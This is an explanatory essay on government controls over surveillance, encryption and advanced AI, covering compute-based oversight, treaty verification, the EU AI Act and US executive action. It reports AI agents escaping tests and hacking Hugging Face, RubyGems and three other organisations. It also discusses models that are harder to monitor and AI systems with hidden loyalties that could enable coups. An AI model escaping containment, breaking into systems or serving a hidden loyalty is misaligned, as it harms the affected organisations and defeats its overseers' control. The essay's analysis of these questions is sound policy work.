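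Estimates of what the anti-money-laundering system achieves are poor, but most are discouraging. In 2011, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized or froze probably around 0.2% of such money, or roughly $3 billion. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that authorities in the EU finally confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, calculated that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover.

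Each part of Pol's comparison is open to dispute. Nobody can observe total criminal income, so the percentages depend on a guess. The cost figures draw on industry surveys, and banks would do some of this work anyway to protect themselves from fraud. Recovered money is also a narrow measure of success, because reports may help convict people or deter them from using banks. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020, it estimated that nearly three-quarters of their investigators had used the reports. But whether investigators used the reports is a much easier test than the one the oversight board applied to phone records, which was whether the data had changed the outcome of a case.

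Governments have reversed some financial reporting requirements. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report who owned them, after business groups had fought it in court. Those groups were organised and faced an unfamiliar demand, whereas ordinary bank customers seldom learn that a report exists and pay for the system through slightly higher charges.

### Two disputes over encryption

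Apple offers end-to-end encryption for files and backups in its cloud storage, so that only the user, and not Apple, can read them. In early 2025, the press revealed that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to this data, reportedly for users anywhere in the world. British law forbids companies to disclose such orders. Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users in February and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which refused the government's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

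In August 2025, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the press reported a new order limited to British users. American pressure may have protected people outside Britain, though British users still could not turn the feature on. Opposition within Britain had achieved less, partly because Parliament had never voted on the order and officials would not confirm that it existed.

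In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order companies to search private messages for images of child sexual abuse. On encrypted services, this would probably have meant scanning messages on the user's own phone before they were sent. The European Parliament wanted to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages and limit the searches to suspects. The member states failed to agree for more than three years. When Germany made clear in October 2025 that it would not support compulsory scanning, Denmark, which was chairing the talks, dropped it from the proposal. The member states agreed on a version without compulsory scanning in November.

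Opponents had therefore stopped the compulsory measure among the member states for the time being, but Parliament and the member states still had to negotiate the final law. The new version would let companies continue to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily and require the Commission to consider later whether compulsory scanning was necessary. A temporary law from 2021 already allowed voluntary scanning. The EU had extended that law from August 2024 to April 2026, which suggests that letting an existing power expire was harder than blocking a new one.

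### Which powers end?

| Power | Expiry date | Public knowledge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 restrictions in democracies | Usually | High | Mostly ended |
| US bulk telephone records | Yes, but Congress postponed it | None until 2013 | Narrowed in 2015, ended by 2020 |
| Section 702 | Yes | Partial | Repealed in June 2026, but collection continued |
| Bank reporting | None | The rules are public, the reports are secret | Permanent and growing |
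| British order to Apple | None known | Only through leaks | Reportedly narrowed |
| Compulsory message scanning in the EU | Never adopted | High | Blocked by the member states in 2025 |

Publicity appears to be the most important of the three safeguards. Without it, legislators renewed Section 215 with no proper public debate, and judges heard no opposing argument. Once a power is public, an expiry date helps because supporters have to win a vote to keep it. Bank reporting has no expiry date, so its opponents would have to win a vote to end it. Courts can rule a measure unlawful, as in New Zealand, but governments often respond by passing a better law instead of giving up the power.

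Intrusive powers tend to last when private companies do the monitoring, when the burden on each person is small, and when other countries expect the rules to stay in place. Secrecy also helps them last. For example, Congress relaxed its controls on nuclear information much less than its controls on the ownership of nuclear fuel.

These cases are few and dissimilar, and nobody assigned expiry dates or publicity at random. Legislators may attach expiry dates mainly to powers they already doubt. The phone programme was also nearly useless, so it might have ended without a deadline. The table also leaves out any power that is still secret.

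The pandemic restrictions may have ended more because the emergency passed than because of their design. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen or a dangerous AI model does not go away, so officials could argue at every renewal that the danger is as great as before. Controls on such a technology may therefore persist, as bank reporting has, even if legislators give them an expiry date.

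## How far would control of advanced AI have to reach?

Most citizens would hardly notice permanent controls on a few hundred data centres, but extending them to every laptop would be much closer to Bostrom's freedom tag. How far the controls must reach depends largely on how much computing power it takes to make a dangerous model, and that amount has been falling.

### Who would be watched?

A company trains a frontier model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on far less hardware. A government could step in at six points between the chip factory and the user.

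| Point of control | What the state would control | Whom it would watch |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Production and sale of AI chips | A few manufacturers and their customers |
| Data centres | The size and purpose of training runs | Cloud companies, AI developers and other owners of large clusters |
| Model weights | Theft, copying and publication | Developers' staff, and for published models anyone who downloads them |
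| Access to models | Who may use a model through its developer, and on what terms | Account holders, including many businesses |
| Researchers | Work on better training methods and chips | Hundreds to tens of thousands of specialists |
| Users | What people ask a model to do | Potentially hundreds of millions of people |

Control would have to reach the fewest companies at the chip production stage. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter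 than humans at all cognitive tasks.

The number of researchers the state would have to monitor depends on how broadly it applies its controls. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

### How inspectors would check a training run

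MIRI's draft treaty describes such a check in unusual detail. It measures computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and it would work roughly as follows:

1. Monitors track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country also registers its existing clusters of more than 16 H100s, with their locations and, where available, serial numbers.
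2. Before a training run of more than 10^22 operations, the developer shows officials its code and data and estimates the total computation. Runs above 10^24 are forbidden.
3. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
4. During the run, inspectors check that the chips are doing what the developer declared.
5. Intelligence agencies and police look for undeclared clusters, using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. A state can also request a challenge inspection, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

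The fourth step is technically the hardest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices, vetted by both sides, that would record random samples of the data passing between parts of a cluster. Inspectors could also repeat randomly chosen segments of the training and check that the results roughly match. A log of jobs would not be enough because an operator could split one large run into several that look small, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. A full transcript, with saved copies of the model and everything needed to repeat the run, is much harder to fake. But it contains most of what a company wants to hide from its competitors, so inspectors would need something like the managed access used at chemical plants.

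None of these checks requires anyone to read a user's conversations. That could change if governments act late. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model is dangerous to run, the state has to control its use as well as its training, which takes more invasive measures. In August 2025, they thought existing models probably could not yet substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence, but models have improved a good deal since then.

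### Which parts exist in 2026?

Only parts of a system for controlling advanced AI exist. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to report models above a compute threshold. Several AI companies monitor their users for attempts to make biological weapons. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could show where its chips were, but installing it was optional for customers. No international agency has the right to enter a data centre and check what is being trained there.

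The largest sites are easy to find, since a data centre with 100,000 chips needs a huge building and as much electricity as a city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Chips that report on themselves would reduce the need for inspectors. A 2024 estimate was that developing versions able to resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025. Until such chips exist, inspectors have to be on site or existing chips have to be switched off. Permanent inspectors are not unusual in dangerous industries. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant.

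### How the reach could grow

The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the speed of all the chips together. Suppose a model needs 10^25 operations, and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's top speed at a common level of precision. On 1,000 chips, the run takes:

10^25 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

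But better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is:

C(t) = C(0) ÷ g^t

Based on past trends, Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations required falls to a third each year. After five years, it would be 243 times smaller, or about 4 × 10^22. Eight H100 chips could perform that many operations in about 150 days. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, the chips would cost about $250,000, which a small company or a well-funded criminal group could afford.

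The rate at which language models become more efficient is very uncertain. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that their efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. Over five years, the rates in that interval would produce gains of anywhere from about 25-fold to about 2,600-fold.

| Efficiency doubles every | Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after five years | Time on eight chips |
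|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 1.9-fold | 4 × 10^23 | About 4 years |
| 8.4 months | 2.7-fold | 7 × 10^22 | About 260 days |
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 4 × 10^22 | About 150 days |
| 5.3 months | 4.8-fold | 4 × 10^21 | About 2 weeks |

Even the slow end of this range may overstate progress on small computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain since 2012 came from changes that help most at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself. Developers can also improve a model after it is trained. Kembery cites gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute for less than 1% of the cost. A limit on the original training run would miss these gains.

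The most capable models may still need large sites, because leading developers can use the same better algorithms on far more chips. Governments could therefore keep track of these models even after older capabilities had spread, and defenders might have better models than attackers. But if a fixed level of capability is enough to help someone make a pathogen, better models elsewhere do not remove the danger. The number of people able to cause a disaster, which strongly affected the risk in the earlier calculation, would still rise.

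A fixed limit on chips would therefore protect less each year. To keep the same protection on the threefold trend, MIRI's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after the next, and less than one after the third. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower its limit on computation as algorithms improve. If the limit keeps falling, it eventually covers ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try, so they propose to stop the algorithms from improving.

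### An international halt

MIRI's proposed treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep their chips if they accepted monitoring.

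The proposal would protect ordinary users' privacy but restrict researchers' freedom. Its control would be intrusive for data centres and almost total for frontier AI research. Scher and colleagues cite the "born secret" rule for nuclear data as a precedent. The halt might last for decades. A technical body would set the limits, subject to a veto by either the United States or China, the first two members of the governing council. Voters in other democracies would have little influence.

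Critics of strict chip controls object that AI chips are not much like uranium. Large amounts of uranium are useful mainly for bombs and electricity, while AI chips are useful for almost anything. A government can guard uranium without asking what anyone does with the electricity, but according to these critics, nobody has found a way to detect only the dangerous uses of chips while leaving the rest private. A government that controlled the world's chips could also use that great power to make its rule permanent, especially when many democracies are weakening. The critics accept some export controls and identity checks on customers, but think harsh measures could create a catastrophic risk larger than the one they remove.

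MIRI's best reply is that doing nothing may concentrate power even more. Scher and colleagues expect that, without a halt, a private company would probably build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it. They argue that governments could limit abuse through shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. Monitoring under their treaty would aim to detect large training runs, which differ physically from most other work. With 2025 methods, for example, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could confine a data centre to running models.

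That reply is fairly convincing as long as dangerous training requires thousands of chips. It weakens as the number falls, because inspectors then have to distinguish one small dangerous job from millions of harmless ones. The research ban is supposed to keep the number from falling, but it would have to work in every country, and a discovery that fits in a short paper is harder to contain than a shipment of chips.

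### One national project, and rivals who might sabotage it

A government could instead take over the frontier developers or merge them into a single national project. This would give it total control of the technology, at least within its own country. It would leave fewer sites to guard and end the race between domestic companies. Users outside the project might notice little change, just as most Americans noticed little change when the government owned all the plutonium.

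Unlike plutonium, advanced AI could give orders and carry them out. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that it could let a few people seize power, even in an established democracy. Soldiers and officials can refuse to join a coup, but AI systems that replaced them might be loyal to one leader. Developers could also give these systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself and use them for strategy, weapons design or cyberattacks.

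A single project would make exclusive access more likely, since no rival company would have comparable systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for hidden loyalties, rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, and sharing capabilities among several bodies so they can check each other. Supporters of a national project could reply that private ownership has the same problem, because a company's executives are not elected and might face fewer checks than a minister. This is a good argument for applying the safeguards to companies too, but a weaker one for nationalisation, which would bring the AI and the army under the same leaders.

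Rival states might not let such a project finish. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to disable any AI project that threatens their security, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It resembles nuclear deterrence, except that a state would strike the project before its rival could use the result. Hendrycks and his co-authors think an American crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation.

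Deterrence of this kind requires little control over a state's own citizens, because its spies and hackers would mostly target foreign data centres. But sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers made their projects very resistant to sabotage, states would have to rely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's best reply is that superpowers would not tolerate a large disadvantage in AI anyway, so states would do better to prepare for the standoff.

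The threat of sabotage also works only if a rival can find the target. A state may deter another state that has an enormous data centre, but it can hardly deter a group with eight chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore combine deterrence with nonproliferation, which means keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other hostile groups.

### Could society defend itself instead?

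In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is a losing strategy. They point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that costs keep falling, so keeping restrictions effective would require "increasingly draconian measures". One stolen file of weights or one cheaper training method could also defeat a ban.

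They propose resilience, which means reducing the damage a capable attacker can do. A model cannot detect whether a persuasive email it writes is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely more on spam filters, secure browsers and staff training. Against biological attacks, they would screen DNA orders and restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment. This still involves monitoring some people, such as biologists who order certain sequences, but without monitoring or restricting general computing.

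Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from liberal principle that a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think the probability of an AI catastrophe is such a belief. MIRI, by contrast, cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures are personal judgements, with no record of similar events or precise model behind them. If they are right, the figures cannot justify a ban by themselves, but rejecting the figures does not show that the risk is small.

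Defence may not work against every threat. Scher and colleagues expect AI to help create at least one technology, perhaps a biological weapon, that is cheap to use and too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually works, attackers may have an advantage until hospitals and power companies have fixed their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their own measures, such as encouraging open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. Their strongest reply is that most resilience measures, including early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, are useful whichever side is right about superintelligence.

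Kembery would keep some restrictions even after computing power stops being a chokepoint. He expects small models, hidden models, cheap improvements to old models, training spread over many sites, and published weights to undermine present rules together. His measures include:

- Graded access to models, so that a safety researcher could examine more of a model's workings than an anonymous customer could.
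- A limit on anonymous use of online markets for spare computing power. Above it, customers would have to identify themselves or explain their purpose.
- Care in sharing the weights of dangerous models and methods for defeating their safeguards, as biologists take with hazardous information.

These measures would reach many more people than inspections of data centres, and users could move to a platform that ignored the measures. Limits on sharing information also restrict speech. Kembery answers that regulators should first measure how much each kind of access helps malicious users compared with everyone else. He would protect a market for spare computing power from regulation if it added no real risk. He thought this condition might be met in 2024, when one such market offered only 85 advanced chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400.

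Kembery also considers a world in which almost any device as powerful as a smartphone could run something dangerous. He calls regulating all of them a "colossal and impossible" task. Such a world would be close to Bostrom's "easy nukes", and neither graded access nor data centre inspections would be enough.

### Foreign developers and open models

Domestic rules delay a danger only until a foreign developer catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

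Open-weight models may shorten the delay. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different method, it estimated an average lag of about three months. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan also put the gap between the frontier and what is publicly available at a few months at most, but they did not measure it themselves.

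These estimates compare released models, mostly by their benchmark scores. Companies may have better models that they have not released, and an open model can match a closed one on tests but be less reliable in practice. Developers can also train small models on the output of larger ones, so followers may be catching up partly by using the leaders' models. The lag might therefore grow if the leaders stopped.

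A few months to prepare can still be valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan see some merit in testing models before release, because it gives defenders time to prepare. Software companies can fix many security holes in three months, but few countries could replace their hospitals' computers or build up stocks of a new vaccine that quickly.

A government that wanted a longer delay would have to go further. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to license model releases, restrict open weights and limit access to capable models, and they ask whether it would also restrict the movement of researchers. If the weights came from abroad, it would have to block websites and punish downloads to stop its own citizens from using them. Control that began with a few companies would then extend to private computers, and foreign attackers would still have their copies.

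The United States tried something similar with encryption in the 1990s. It restricted exports of encryption software, opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, and proposed a back door for the government. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Courts and the executive branch eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Giving up control was fairly safe because encryption protects far more people than it endangers. A government that gave up on containing a model able to design pathogens would need to have other defences ready by then.

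## Can the European Union regulate AI that it mostly does not build?

Most leading AI models come from American or Chinese companies, so the European Union depends on the companies it regulates. Its main tool is the AI Act, a 2024 law that lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, question and fine these companies, test their models, and ban a model from the European market. By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only its power to question them.

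### What a developer has to do

The Act calls a model general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53, a company that puts such a model on the European market must keep technical documentation, tell other businesses what they need to know to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open models are usually exempt from the first two duties.

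Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

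Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which would take the 1,000 chips in the earlier example about 290 days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as how many business users the model has. It can change the threshold too, and will probably need to. If the computation needed to match a given model keeps falling threefold each year, a developer could use about 3 × 10^24 operations to match a model trained with 10^25 a year earlier, and the presumption would not apply.

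A company does not need permission to train or release a model, so these duties are ordinary regulation. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code describing one way to comply. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

### What the Commission may do

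The Commission's AI Office has enforced these duties since 2 August 2026. It normally starts by asking for information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The office may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* allows the Commission to "request" that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the article calls these requests, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, although any request must be "necessary and appropriate". Before making a request, the Commission can also negotiate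 with the provider and make its promises binding.

| Power | Placement | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Ordinary regulation, near the border with intrusive control | EU courts, at the latest when a fine follows |
| Evaluate a model | Intrusive: access on demand to private code | EU General Court, if the Commission issues a binding decision |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Ordinary, like a recall of a medicine, though severe | EU General Court |
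| Fine up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Ordinary | EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |
| Inspect premises and interview people | Intrusive | EU General Court, if the Commission issues a binding decision |

The last power covers AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model, but not the model itself. Companies can appeal from the General Court to the EU's Court of Justice on points of law.

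No judge has to approve an evaluation in advance, and a lawsuit does not automatically suspend a decision. The plumbing firm in Idaho had stronger protection. SpringLex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) does give providers some rights before the Commission acts. These come from product-safety law, which requires officials to give reasons and normally to allow at least ten working days for a reply.

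These powers have a narrow reach because they apply to companies, not the public. But the Commission asks developers how they monitor models after release, and some developers may respond by watching their users more closely.

### From August to December 2026

The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set dealt with security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

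By then the Commission also had accidents to investigate. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then said its models had hacked three organisations. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with the software platform RubyGems.

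Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

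In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. Companies have had to answer these requests, but there is no evidence yet that the requests have made any model safer.

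The Commission may not have power over such accidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The first recital in the Council of the European Union's text gives the Act's purpose as improving the internal market, which suits a law regulating products better than one regulating laboratories.

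The European Commission says that a provider's duties run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. Its spokesman told AFP that the Commission can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament disagree, saying in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that Europeans are unprotected during testing. The Commission's reading of the law seems stronger for a model that the provider later sells in Europe than for one it keeps to itself. EU judges could settle the matter, but probably only after the Commission penalises a provider that then sues.

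The AI Office is also small. Days before its powers began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 staff, and AFP later put the total at around 125. The Commission is still building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). An open letter summarised by Uuk warns that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to do its own checks of claims about computing power and test results.

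### What the July 2026 law postponed and added

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few days before enforcement began. It left the main duties on frontier models in place but postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. According to the recitals, the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. Most systems on sale by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so companies have a reason to launch early.

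The amending law also added the inspection power and two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The bans cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general image tool can break the bans if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide sales, and individuals can complain or go to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

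### Limits on the state

Article 5 of the Act binds public authorities as well as companies, and most of its bans have applied since February 2025. It forbids social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. It also forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Police may not use AI to predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime.

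Live facial recognition by police in public places is illegal, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow this, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If police ran a system like Bostrom's freedom tag with live facial recognition, it would break these rules.

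Rights groups such as Access Now and Amnesty International object that the state keeps too many exceptions:

- The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security or defence.
- The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not police stations or border posts.
- Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.
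- Police can match faces in recorded footage under looser rules than for live video.

The last exception soon mattered in Hungary, where parliament voted in March 2025 to let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including Budapest Pride. Critics said this broke the Act, but that depended partly on whether the matching counted as live.

The national security exception matters more to the choice between catastrophe and control, because a government that wanted to watch everyone would probably say it was preventing mass death. An intelligence agency could then use methods that the Act forbids to police, restrained only by other law, such as the European Court of Human Rights' conditions for bulk interception. The July 2026 law also temporarily weakened the limits by postponing rules for high-risk systems in policing, migration and the courts.

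### What an earlier EU rule cost

The best-known evidence that EU rules discourage invention concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of available apps, and that launches of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimate that the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

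Much of the estimated loss comes from apps that nobody launched. Developers can't tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so when they launch fewer apps, fewer succeed. But the estimate leaves out the value of better privacy. The comparison over time also lacks a clean control group, because developers sell the same apps inside and outside Europe, and Google was tightening its own app rules in the same period.

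Little of this applies to frontier AI. A few thousand euros in legal costs can stop someone from launching a small app, but hardly matters to a company that spends tens of millions or more on training a model. The postponed high-risk rules are a closer parallel, because they will affect many small firms. The amending law extends some concessions for small companies to slightly larger ones, which may reduce the effect.

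In *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship* (Hendrix, 2026), Paul Nemitz, who led the Commission's work on the GDPR, says the EU's recent proposals to loosen its rules are largely not based on evidence. He is defending his own record, but nobody, including his opponents, can measure what the high-risk rules cost, because those rules do not yet apply.

### Two losses of access in June 2026

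European users had no warning and no recourse when the US directive cut off Anthropic's most capable models. The same month, Apple announced it would not offer Siri AI to iPhone users in the EU, citing an impasse with regulators over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open up to rivals. Fortunato, in Social Europe, observes that Europe could not prevent the US directive or compel Apple to offer Siri AI.

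Weaker European rules would not have helped in Anthropic's case, because its own government had stopped it from supplying the models. They might have helped in Apple's case, because the company declined to sell under the existing rules. But Apple's refusal may also have been a bargaining position. In 2024, Apple held back an earlier set of AI features from the EU, citing the same law, and released many of them there the following spring.

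The EU's dependence on foreign AI can also delay safety supervision. The New Indian Express reports that, after US export control orders, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

### Does market access give the EU enough leverage?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect". Companies want to sell to Europe's roughly 450 million people, and following one strict standard everywhere is often cheaper than making two products. The effect is strongest when a product is hard to split into regional versions. A developer that trains one model for all its customers cannot easily protect only the European copy from theft. Apple, by contrast, can switch off a feature in individual countries.

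Developers have before now made concessions to stay in Europe. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. ChatGPT returned about a month later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. More recently, the largest developers answered the Commission's first questions, and most had already signed its code.

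Exclusion from the European market is probably a stronger threat than a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales, or about 11 days of sales. If Europe supplied 15% of its sales, a company shut out for a year would lose about 55 days of sales. A company in a close race might accept the fine to avoid delaying a model, but it would be less willing to give up the market.

But exclusion would also hurt European users, and the American government might retaliate. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The EU official quoted by AFP conceded that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms. A market ban also would not stop an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California from breaking into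 European computers, or remove copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

The EU has considerable leverage over how companies test and document the models they want to sell in Europe, much less over models they keep in the laboratory, and almost none over an American order to withhold a model. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, wants Europe to build its own chips and cloud services, set up a publicly funded "CERN for AI" (named after the physics laboratory near Geneva), and work more closely with countries such as Canada. A European laboratory could make Europe less dependent on foreign AI, but it would take years and would at first need a large number of imported chips.

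ASML's chip-printing machines already give Europe one chokepoint. The Dutch government has restricted exports of these machines to China, partly under American pressure. Using them as leverage against the United States would be much harder, because ASML makes their light sources there.

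## Does the United States control advanced AI by law or by executive discretion?

In early December 2026, the US federal government, unlike the European Union, had no statute on frontier AI safety. Yet in June it had made Anthropic suspend its most capable models worldwide. It relied on an executive order, a voluntary accord, and older laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as export control. The binding safety rules for developers came from a few states.

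### The June order

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity. Trump signed it on 2 June. It tells officials to design a framework that works like this:

1. The National Security Agency runs classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence, and its director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
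2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
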